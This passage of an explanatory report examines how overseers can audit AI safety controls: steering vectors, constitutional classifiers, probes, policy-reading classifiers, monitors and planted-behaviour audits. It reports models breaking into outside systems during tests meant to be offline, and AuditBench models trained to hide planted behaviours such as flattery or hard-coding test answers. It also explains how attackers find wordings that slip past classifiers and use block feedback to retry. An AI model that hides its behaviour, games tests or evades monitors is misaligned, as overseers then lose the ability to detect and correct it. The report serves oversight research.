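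Ong and colleagues found that a vector's similarity to vectors for other behaviors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. This is partly because similarity is the same in both directions, while side effects can differ. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Low similarity to the model's refusal direction was also no evidence that a vector would leave refusals unchanged. Their own method, which uses only the unsteered model, could help an overseer decide what to test, but it correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease in only 68% to 78% of cases.

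### The label is a hypothesis

A developer who labels a vector "sycophancy" is proposing that the direction represents sycophancy. The vector can lower the sycophancy score even if the label is wrong.

One difficulty is that different vectors can have the same effect. In the toy example, the later layers ignored the third activation, so (2, 1, 7) would have exactly the same effect as (2, 1, 0), although their cosine similarity is only 0.30. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) generalizes this argument to show that adding any direction the later layers ignore to a steering vector gives another vector with the same effect. The proof is an approximation that holds for small changes, and a real model may ignore a direction on one prompt and use it on another.

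Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in two models. For each trait, they compared the usual vector with one that follows the main direction of variation in the activations. The two vectors had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the average trait scores they produced differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The scores cover only one trait at a time, so Venkatesh and Kurapath's conclusion that such vectors are behaviorally equivalent is too strong. When they compared the models' raw outputs, adding a direction at right angles to the formality vector changed the output of Qwen2.5 3B by 40.9 units, almost as much as the formality vector itself had (43.7). Two vectors can therefore produce the same formality score but different answers.

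Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern when they wrote the contrast examples in seven prompt formats. Vectors from the same examples had similarities as low as 0.07 across formats, but all seven formats worked about equally well. If an auditor recomputes a vector from the disclosed examples and gets different numbers, a different format could be the cause. If the recomputed and deployed vectors have the same effect on the intended trait, the auditor still has to compare their side effects.

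A direction can also represent something other than what its name suggests. Lu and colleagues found that angel and demon personas lie at similar distances from the Assistant on the Assistant Axis, but only the demon often gave harmful answers, so the axis is not a measure of safety. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that a vector may seem to repair a model's reasoning when it merely pushes the model toward one answer label. A "caution" vector could mislead in the same way by making "no" more likely whatever the question. The paper recommends applying the vector to tasks the model already does well and plotting how often it gives each answer before and after steering.

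A high detection score is no evidence that a vector works as a control. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that combine information from different tokens. They found vectors that reliably separated texts with a trait from texts without it, but reduced the trait when added. Reversing a vector's sign where their method called for it improved an established form of steering in 27 of 30 experiments.

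### What an average hides

A steering vector can have the right effect on average but the wrong effect on many requests. Suppose that steering lowers a flattery score by 3 points on 70 requests and raises it by 2 points on 30. The average falls by 1.5 points, even though 30 of the 100 answers became more flattering. If those 30 requests came from people asking about their health, the average would be a poor basis for approving the vector.

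Braun and colleagues found about this proportion in practice. Their test questions had two possible answers, and they measured how steering changed the model's preference between them. On about a third of the questions, the preference moved away from the intended answer, though not necessarily far enough to change the model's choice. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior. Tan and colleagues had reported the same problem in 2024, and the newer work helps explain it. Steering was more reliable when the individual pairs of contrast examples differed in similar directions, and when the activations with and without the trait overlapped little along the vector. An overseer who has the model and the examples can calculate both before steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a longer account of this research, concludes that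 a single straight direction is too simple for many behaviors.

*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. Raising the strength to 8 steered almost all of them, but often made the answers incoherent or off-topic.

### Several boundaries instead of one direction

If one direction is too simple, a developer can learn several. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) uses several to define a flat-sided region of activation space called the safety polytope. The method converts an activation into a list of features *z* and learns a set of boundaries, each with its own weights *φ* and limit *ξ*. A text counts as safe only if *φ* · *z* ≤ *ξ* for every boundary. When an activation falls outside this region, the control can flag the text or steer the activation back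 in.

Imagine two features, one that tracks violence and one that tracks fraud, and three boundaries:

- *z*₁ ≤ 2
- *z*₂ ≤ 3
- *z*₁ + *z*₂ ≤ 4

The activation (1.5, 2.8) is within the first two boundaries, but its coordinates sum to 4.3, so the control flags it. An overseer could call the first boundary "violence" and the second "fraud." The boundary on the sum depends on both coordinates and has no obvious name.

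The polytope's developers report that its boundaries specialize in different kinds of harm, even though they withheld the harm categories during training. They checked this afterwards against the 14 categories of BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless chat answers. If the claim holds, an overseer could review the control one kind of harm at a time, as with the clauses of a written rule.

The evidence only partly supports the claim that each boundary has one meaning. The paper notes that many boundaries rarely reacted to any violation in the training data, so they had no visible specialty. Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, trained a separate set of boundaries for each category. When they started from random directions with a small model, the best number of boundaries ranged from 5 to 25. For categories such as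 discrimination and violence, extra boundaries mostly duplicated existing ones. They then changed the features so that only a few are active for any one text. With these features, two boundaries were enough for 12 of the 14 categories in Qwen3.5 9B, with accuracies of roughly 95% to 99%. A few flat boundaries can therefore separate a recognizable kind of harm from safe text. But the developers assigned each set its category in advance, so the result doesn't confirm that boundaries trained without categories have one meaning each. They also tested on the same dataset they trained on, and didn't test against deliberate attacks.

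An overseer can test whether a boundary's name is accurate by switching the boundary off. If a boundary named "fraud" specializes in fraud, the control should then miss more fraud and little else. The result is harder to interpret if another boundary catches the same fraud, just as deleting a sentence from a prompt may change little if another sentence overlaps with it. The overseer should also try harmless texts with the same vocabulary, such as a bank's leaflet on avoiding scams. A boundary that flags the leaflet may be responding to words about fraud instead of attempts to commit it.

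### What a developer would have to disclose

To reproduce a deployed steering vector, an outsider needs at least:

- the exact version of the model, its system prompt, and any other vectors in use, since *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that some pairs of traits interfere when applied together
- the vector's numbers and the contrast examples, with their prompt format and the rule for discarding examples
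- the layer and how the developer counts layers, the place within the layer, and the tokens at which steering applies
- the strength and sign, the typical size of the activations at that layer, and any condition that switches the vector on
- for a cap, the limit and the data and languages that the developer used to set it

Testing the vector requires a written statement of its intended effect, along with the results for each request, not just the average. The results should cover the unsteered model, the random and shuffled controls, several safety benchmarks, and every language in which the company offers the model.

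For an open model, publishing the vector carries some risk, because anyone can reverse its sign. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the Assistant, the rate of harmful answers to a jailbreak rose from 51.1% to 57.7%. But anyone with the model's weights could compute a similar vector, so secrecy offers little protection. With a closed model, an outsider can't insert the vector even if the company publishes it. To test its effect, the outsider would need the company to let them send the same requests with the vector on and off.

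## Safety classifiers trained from a written policy

Developers train some safety classifiers on data generated from pages of written policy. An overseer can read the policy, but the classifier's weights determine which requests it blocks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a classifier that Anthropic built to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

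### From the policy to the weights

The process starts with a "constitution," a list of harmful categories and a list of harmless ones. In the published constitution on chemical weapons, the harmful list covers acquiring, producing and delivering tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless list has more than 100 entries, including school chemistry and "making a sandwich." It also includes crimes such as phishing, because this classifier screens only for chemical weapons content. Everything is readable at this stage, so a reader can spot ambiguities. For example, the harmful list contains "data on how to access chemical laboratories," while the harmless list contains "accessing a college laboratory," so a student's question about lab access might fall under either.

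Some entries may be there to correct the classifier, not to state policy. Sharma and colleagues found in early experiments that they could reduce false positives by adding harmless categories that a previous version of the classifier had wrongly blocked. Including data generated from the harmless list also improved robustness to attacks by over 40%.

Next, a language model without safety training writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates, paraphrases and disguises these examples to add variety. An overseer can read any one example, but not all of them. Most labels have no reasons attached, because no person decides each case. One harmless category is "very basic or vague information" about chemical weapons, and the examples the model writes for it help determine what the classifier treats as "very basic." Borderline cases may also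 be scarce, because Sharma and colleagues advise developers to check that harmless examples don't come too close to the boundary, where they would make the training data noisy.

The developers then fine-tune a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, into an input classifier for requests and an output classifier for answers. The output classifier produces a new score after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through. After fine-tuning, the rule exists only as weights, which also contain things that didn't come from the constitution. A version of Haiku that already had safety training was a worse starting point than one without it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the earlier training had taught the model a different idea of harm, such as treating all discussion of explosives as harmful.

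With every conversation, the input classifier also receives a fixed instruction to flag any attempt to teach Claude a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. Neither list in the constitution contains that rule, so a control meant for chemical weapons could flag a novelist who teaches Claude an invented language.

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers. They kept the one that caught the most attacks within three limits on false positives, such as 5% on single questions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. These limits are readable and make a large difference, but they aren't in the constitution, and nobody could have predicted the following refusal rates from it. An early prototype that put robustness first refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. After changes that included new thresholds, a longer harmless list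 and more training data, a classifier with the same purpose refused about 1.74%. The chemical-weapons classifier increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

An average refusal rate can hide that some users are wrongly refused far more often than others. The chemical-weapons classifier wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a much harder science test. The harmless list mentions high-school chemistry several times, and the classifier seems to have learned that easy chemistry is harmless. An audit of the weights alone would miss bugs in the surrounding software. While outsiders were attacking the prototype, one such bug let through up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it.

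### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues presented a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026). They had found attacks that succeeded because the old system judged answers without seeing the requests, and an answer can look harmless until it is read with its request. Their exchange classifier reads the request first, then keeps reassessing the whole exchange as the answer grows. It was more robust than the old pair of classifiers but cost 50% more to run.

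Using a probe reduced the computation the system needs, because the probe reuses activations that Claude already computes when it writes an answer. The probe only multiplies them by trained weights and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They smooth the probe's score over neighboring tokens so that one odd word can't trigger the probe.

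The probe can also be another step removed from the policy. Cunningham and colleagues trained it to match the scores of another classifier, which had learned from generated examples. They report that training directly on the examples' labels worked about as well.

The production system combines these parts:

1. The probe scores every exchange while Claude is answering.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues and no other classifier sees it.
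3. If the score exceeds the threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. This happened with about 5.5% of traffic.
4. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Each *z* is the sum that goes into the sigmoid function. Suppose the system refuses when the final value is above 0, the probe gives 1.0 and the second classifier gives −1.0. The result is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, so the system refuses an exchange that the second classifier alone would have allowed. If the second classifier gives −1.5, the result is −0.125, and the answer continues. The formula gives the second classifier less weight than the probe, although Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, compares escalating an exchange to that classifier with referring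 a case to a manager.

Combining the scores helps because the probe and the second classifier tend to make different mistakes. In the experiments, equal weights worked almost as well as the best weights. The constitution provides no basis for choosing a weight of 0.50 over 0.55, yet the choice changes the outcome in some cases. To explain a refusal, an overseer needs a log of both individual scores and the combined score.

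### What the reported numbers measure

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
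| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The production system's reported 40-fold cost reduction is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. Relative to the old system, the reduction is about 29-fold. Both figures cover only the cost of the safeguard, not of running Claude. Some of the savings came from newer models and better software. Anthropic estimates that the production system would add about 1% to the computing cost of Claude Opus 4.

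The refusal rate of 0.05% means the system flagged one query in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues measured it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment, in which a system normally scores real traffic without acting on it. Anthropic calls this the refusal rate "on harmless queries," but the paper defines it as the share of all queries, including harmful ones. Since nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, the false-positive rate is probably no higher than about 0.05%. The refusal rate doesn't measure what share of harmful queries the system missed.

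Anthropic also reports an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%, but the 0.38% was the increase in refusals in a much smaller sample. In the table above, refusals fell by only about a third from the old system, and the two systems without a probe refused fewer queries than the production system. Scientists could still have a problem despite the low average, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

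The third figure, 1,700 hours, measures the time people spent red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues estimated 1,736 hours from server logs, covering about 198,000 attempts. The attackers found one high-risk vulnerability, too few to establish a precise rate, and no attack that got answers to all eight questions. The result also depends on who is attacking. For the two-stage system without a probe, participants in the paid program found no attack that answered every question in full detail. Experts outside the program found universal attacks on it, but they needed automated tools and a lot of work.

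None of the three numbers measures how closely the system follows its constitution. To measure that, an overseer would need separate results for each category on the two lists.

### Google DeepMind's production probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts selected and labeled the main examples in the training data, which didn't come from a constitution. The findings guided the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

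Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold to minimize a weighted average of its error rates on several datasets, and they published the weights. Wrongly flagging ordinary requests has a weight of 50, missing attacks 5, and wrongly flagging harmless security questions 2. An overseer can read these weights and object to them, just as they could object to a clause in a written rule.

They also reported what happens when one weight changes. In an earlier version, missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5. These are the results for the probe they used in most later experiments:

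| Error | Weight of 1 for misses | Weight of 5 for misses |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |

The experts' labels were the same in both versions. Changing one number roughly halved the misses on short attacks and more than tripled the false positives among people asking legitimate security questions.

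Good test results may not hold for new kinds of input. One standard type of probe missed 9.98% of short attacks but 87.88% of attacks in very long inputs, which its training data didn't include. The probe in the table above, designed for this problem, missed 3.03% of the attacks in very long inputs.

Like Anthropic, Kramár and colleagues tested a combination of a probe and a language model, but they divided the work differently. Their probe allows requests with low scores and flags those with high scores by itself, and the language model decides only the cases in between. With fewer than 10% of requests going to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. A low probe score ends the review in both designs, but in Anthropic's system a high score always leads to a second reading. Nothing else checks the probe's most confident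 decisions in the Google design, so an overseer would have to examine them closely.

### Policies read at run time

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and similar classifiers take the policy as input at run time, and some also output their reasoning. OpenAI uses a tool of this kind internally, called Safety Reasoner, which lets it change policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. An overseer knows exactly which policy text is in force and can change one rule and run the same request again, which isn't possible when the policy has been trained into the weights.

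How a model interprets the policy still depends on its weights. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments about how policies apply, so it learned those experts' reading, which another company may not share. Two models can also apply the same text differently. When Kramár and colleagues gave several Gemini models the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% of short attacks and flagged 14.09% of harmless security questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.01% and flagged 6.71%.

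OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that, when given several policies at once, the larger model judged a text correctly under all of them 46.3% of the time, and Safety Reasoner did so 52.2% of the time. This measure is strict, because a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score only 47%. Still, giving a model the right policy doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

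Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested whether such classifiers depend on the rules they receive. They took texts that violated a policy and deleted only the rule that each text broke, which should have changed the verdict to "safe." The small open model Qwen3 4B changed its verdict 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard 8B, which was built specifically to read policies, changed its verdict only 36% of the time, so it usually kept blocking text that the policy no longer prohibited. Reordering the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.65% to 74.23%. These models are all small, and larger ones may do better. An overseer can run both tests on any policy-reading classifier without seeing its weights.

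Image classifiers also have trouble adapting to policy changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that models could often detect risky content but didn't consistently change their decisions when the policy changed. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tested models under five policies of different strictness. A model trained under the policy at one end of the scale classified every image as safe and scored 0% under the other four.

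An overseer can also check the classifier's written reasoning, but it isn't always reliable. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that recognize a harmful request in their reasoning and then label it safe, and others that block a request after reasoning that supports allowing it. The paper suggests asking whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from the reasoning, both of which an overseer can check in the logs. Even if both answers are yes, the reasoning may not have produced the verdict. OpenAI also warns that its models' reasoning can include policy language that doesn't match the policy they received.

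Li and colleagues' classifier has to name the rule that a text violates, which gives an overseer a specific claim to check. It replaces most of the written reasoning with 10 vectors, so it runs about 11 times as fast as a similar model that reasons in words, but the overseer can't see how it chose the rule.

Run-time policies may also apply to only part of the traffic. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner reviews. If a classifier misses a text, Safety Reasoner never applies the written policy to it. A policy read at run time is easier to change and experiment with, but an overseer still can't approve the control by approving the policy's text.

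### Same policy, different rules

All these systems enforce a rule learned in training, not the written policy itself. Two classifiers trained from the same policy can get the same test results and still enforce different rules.

Take the policy "Block instructions for making dangerous chemicals, and allow other chemistry." Let *d* be how detailed the requested procedure is and *s* how dangerous the substance is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer trains two classifiers on clear examples only, with *d* and *s* both equal to 1 in the harmful ones and both equal to 0 in the harmless ones. The results are:

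- Classifier A blocks a request if 4*d* + 2*s* > 3.
- Classifier B blocks a request if 2*d* + 4*s* > 3.

The two differ because they started from different random weights. On these examples, gradient descent always changes the weights on *d* and *s* by the same amount, so if the weight on *d* starts 2 higher than the weight on *s*, it stays 2 higher. The training data can't correct this difference because both classifiers fit the data perfectly.

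The developer then tests them on 1,000 requests, including 40 borderline ones that annotators marked harmless:

| Requests | Number | *d* | *s* | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for a dangerous chemical | 480 | 1 | 1 | 6.0, block | 6.0, block |
| Everyday chemistry | 480 | 0 | 0 | 0, allow | 0, allow |
| Detailed procedure for a mildly toxic solvent | 20 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.8, block | 2.8, allow |
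| Rough outline of how a dangerous chemical is made | 20 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.8, allow | 3.8, block |

Both classifiers are 98% accurate, miss no harmful requests and have a false-positive rate of 3.8%. Yet they disagree on all 40 borderline requests. A paint company that often asks about solvents would find A almost unusable and have no trouble with B. A historian of chemical warfare would have the opposite experience. The policy doesn't define "instructions" or "dangerous," so we can't use it to decide which classifier is better.

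*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) named this problem and recommended that developers report it along with the error rate. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* measures it by training the same model several times with different random settings and counting the texts on which any two versions disagree. In the example, the figure is 4%. Real systems show similar differences. Two of Kramár and colleagues' probes had almost the same overall error, 2.50% and 2.53%. The first flagged 12.75% of harmless security questions and missed 3.58% of known jailbreaks, while the second flagged 5.37% and missed 11.28%. The two probes had different designs, but the random start also matters, so Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times and kept the version that did best on validation data.

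An overseer could use the discarded versions in an audit by asking the developer to run several of them on real requests and collect the cases on which they disagree. The people responsible for the policy can then decide those cases and add their decisions to the policy and the test set. For a classifier that reads the policy, the overseer can look for disagreements by giving the same policy to different models or by reordering the policy's rules.

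This method won't find errors that all the versions share. If every version had learned that difficult chemistry is dangerous, they would all refuse the same graduate students. To find such errors, the overseer has to write new requests for each category in the written policy, including difficult but harmless requests, and check the system's decisions against the policy.

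## What testing and internal inspection can establish

An overseer who writes new requests to test a control has to decide how many are enough. If the control misses a fraction *p* of harmful requests, and the overseer gives it *n* harmful requests drawn independently and at random from the kind it will meet in use, the probability that it catches all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1%, this probability first falls below 5% at *n* = 299, where it is 4.95%. A control that misses 1% or more of harmful requests would therefore pass a 299-request test less than one time in 20, so if a control passes, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that its true miss rate is under 1%.

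After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* when *n* is large, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is under 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Showing that it is under 1% takes 299 trials if there are no failures and 473 if there is one.

The choice of requests also limits what the trials can show. Harmless requests provide no information about the miss rate, however many the overseer runs. Paraphrases aren't independent trials. If the 299 requests are 10 ideas in different words, and the control treats every version of an idea alike, the overseer has only 10 independent trials, which support only an upper bound of 26% on the miss rate. If a developer repairs the control after a miss and reruns the same requests, a clean result supports no bound, since the repair may work only for those requests.

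### Attackers don't choose at random

The 3/*n* bound applies to the average miss rate over a population of requests, but an attacker looks for the exceptions. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets a forbidden request past the control. An overseer who tries 299 random wordings has a 3% chance of finding one that works, while an attacker who has a computer try 30,000 has a 95% chance. The attacker can then reuse that wording and post it online, and the control will miss every request that uses it.

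Real attackers succeed more often than random attempts would because they learn from each refusal. Red-teaming measures how hard a control is to break for specific people with specific tools and a set amount of time. The 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's two-stage classifier are useful evidence of that kind, but they should not be treated as random trials. There is no reason to expect a bound on the attack success rate calculated that way to hold for the next group of attackers.

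### Rare harm and the flood of false flags

In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, most flags were mistakes because harm was rare. Even with much lower error rates, most flags can still be mistakes if harm is rarer still. Suppose a company handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its control has a miss rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. The control catches 99 of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags about 5,000 of the others, so only about 1.9% of its flags are correct.

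If each flag takes a reviewer five minutes, finding the 99 harmful exchanges takes 425 hours. The reviewer clears about 50 harmless exchanges for each harmful one and may get into the habit of clearing everything. If the company skipped the review and suspended an account for every flag, over 98% of its suspensions would be mistakes.

A second check helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. One that catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones would leave about 94 correct flags and 500 wrong ones, raising the correct share to 16%. Another option is to act only on accounts with repeated flags, but false flags aren't random. If they were, a user with 20 harmless exchanges a day would have a 1% chance of at least one flag but only about a 1 in 21,000 chance of two. The chemical-weapons classifier discussed earlier wrongly flagged about 26% of difficult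 chemistry questions. A chemist who asked it 20 of them in a day could expect about five flags, so acting on repeated flags would single out the chemist.

Appeals give a poor estimate of the number of mistakes because most people don't appeal. If 2% of the 5,000 wrongly flagged users appealed and all of them won, the company would record only 100 mistakes. An overseer should ask for a random sample of all flags, including those nobody contested.

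### No answer key

Misses are harder to count than false positives. A company that runs a chatbot rarely learns what a user did with an answer, so it has no list of the harmful exchanges its control let through. A lender, by contrast, eventually learns which borrowers defaulted and can compare those outcomes with its model's predictions.

Random sampling doesn't solve this when harm is rare. In the example, only one of the 9,994,901 unflagged exchanges is harmful. If the control instead missed half of the harmful exchanges, a reviewer who read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged exchanges would still have a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. The reviewer would spend weeks reading and couldn't tell an excellent control from a bad one.

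Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search with this problem. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access, and found three. The automated search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic noticed the set only while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator.

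The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but it still depends on the accuracy of both the scan and Claude's review, and Claude never saw the transcripts that the scan didn't flag.

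### Checking one monitor against another

When developers have no verified labels to score a monitor against, they often compare it with a stronger monitor. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a monitor in which Claude assesses its own conversations. After each response, the software adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a human should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

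The 78% figure is the monitor's rate of agreement with the stronger classifier, not the share of harmful conversations it catches. Suppose that 1,000 conversations are harmful and that the stronger classifier flags 800 of them and nothing else. Self-assessment then catches 624 of those 800. It may catch anywhere from none to all of the other 200, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 62.4% to 82.4%. The comparison would count any of those 200 that it caught as false positives.

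The two monitors may also overlook the same things. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), explains that Claude learned the task from example assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and was rewarded in part for giving similar priority scores. The report points out that a model trained this way can't detect what its teacher misses. If the stronger classifier misses the same things, comparing the two monitors' results will never reveal them.

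Some of the evidence doesn't depend on this kind of agreement. 凤凰网 reports that when researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, the monitor still detected those harms almost as well, so it wasn't only repeating categories it had memorized. Zhang and colleagues also say that since June it has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In one case, according to the Chinese report, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer. Discoveries like this are good evidence that the monitor adds something, and they also show that the older controls had let misuse through unnoticed.

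If two monitors have unrelated errors, an overseer can use such disagreements to estimate how many harmful conversations both missed. Suppose one monitor finds 80 harmful conversations, the other finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The second monitor caught 60% of what the first found, so if it catches 60% of all harmful conversations, the total is 60/0.6 = 100. The two lists together contain 92, which leaves about 8 that both missed. Shared blind spots make this estimate too low, so the method works best for monitors with different training data and designs, which a teacher and its student don't have.

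Anthropic doesn't use self-assessment to block requests, partly because a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 100,000 wrongly flagged exchanges in the example with 10 million. 凤凰网 also reports that blocking in real time reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54% in a test, because they could see which message had triggered the block and try again. Anthropic instead groups the flags by organization every night and passes accounts with several high-risk flags to its safety team. The monitor is therefore useful mainly when attackers don't get immediate feedback, a condition that its 78% and 94% figures don't reflect.

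### Searching for planted behaviors

All these tests use only the system's inputs and outputs, so an overseer might hope to learn more by looking inside. Researchers can test whether this helps by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether an auditor finds it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behavior in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one method that only rewarded evasive answers and another, called KTO, that also penalized confessions.

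The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a target model and then made 10 guesses about its hidden behavior. A run succeeded if at least one guess was correct. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tools had another language model write many varied prompts for the target. The success rate rose to 58.0% with one of these tools, which had the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

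Tools that used the model's internals did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by more than three points on the KTO models. Steering the target toward honesty had the lowest overall success rate, 22.3%, because steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the auditor wasted time on these false reports.

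The internal tools sometimes found the right clue without helping the auditor. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features that people can name. In a model that cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the answers, it identified a feature for the input and output formats of competition problems, but the auditor went on asking general questions about code. The tool did help with a model biased against AI regulation, raising the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, though the best black-box tools reached 15.

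How the developers trained the model mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. An overseer of a real model doesn't know which type it resembles, and so doesn't know how much a clean audit should reassure them. If the overseer starts with a 10% suspicion of a fault and the auditor never raises a false alarm, a clean audit lowers the suspicion to 4.5% when the auditor finds 58.0% of faults, but only to 8.0% when it finds 22.2%. Even these figures are optimistic, because every model in the benchmark had a planted behavior and the results don't measure how often the auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted faults may also be easier to find than those that arise gradually in ordinary training. But a stronger auditor would probably make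 better use of the tools.

These results are about the main model, which talks with users. A separate safety classifier returns a score, so an auditor can't question it about its motives. Using another model to write varied inputs probably still helps when auditing a classifier. An optimized prompt or a steering vector acts through the main model, so an overseer could run the whole investigation twice, once with the control on and once with it off.

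### Changing a concept inside the model

Internal access looks more promising when the overseer has a specific question, such as whether a lending model depends on an applicant's gender. The usual black-box test changes "he" to "she" in an application and compares the results. It can miss a model that infers gender from other details, such as an occupation. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, change the concept in the model's activations instead. Their audit has six steps:

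1. Describe where and how people will use the model.
2. State a requirement, for example that gender must not affect the credit decision.
3. Write test applications.
4. Compute a steering vector for gender from other texts.
5. Remove explicit signs of gender from the applications and steer the model in both directions while it reads them.
6. Measure how much the decisions change and compare this with a limit.

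In the fifth step, the software first removes the activation's existing component along the gender direction. Suppose that gender is the first of the activation's two numbers, that an application produces (3, 2), and that the steering vector is (1.5, 0). Removing the gender component gives a neutral version, (0, 2). Adding the steering vector then gives (1.5, 2), and subtracting it gives (−1.5, 2). If the later layers compute a credit score of 0.1 times the first number plus 0.3 times the second, the score is 0.75 when the vector is added and 0.45 when it is subtracted. The application is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the overseer's change along the gender direction.

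Cyberey and colleagues ran this audit on simulated decisions in court trials, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. They consistently found substantial dependence on protected attributes, even where the standard black-box test suggested little or none. A different black-box test then confirmed that the models had a bias the standard one had missed. This confirmation is important because a steering vector can represent something other than its label, so a result that appeared only under steering would be hard to trust. The method measures what happens when someone activates a concept, so an overseer still needs real applications to learn how many people the bias affects.

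The experiments used language models as decision-makers, not as safety controls, but the method would suit a classifier built from a language model. An overseer could steer the classifier along a direction for the user's nationality or dialect and check whether the harm score changes. Like any use of steering vectors, this requires access to the weights or the developer's cooperation.

### Comparing weights before and after training

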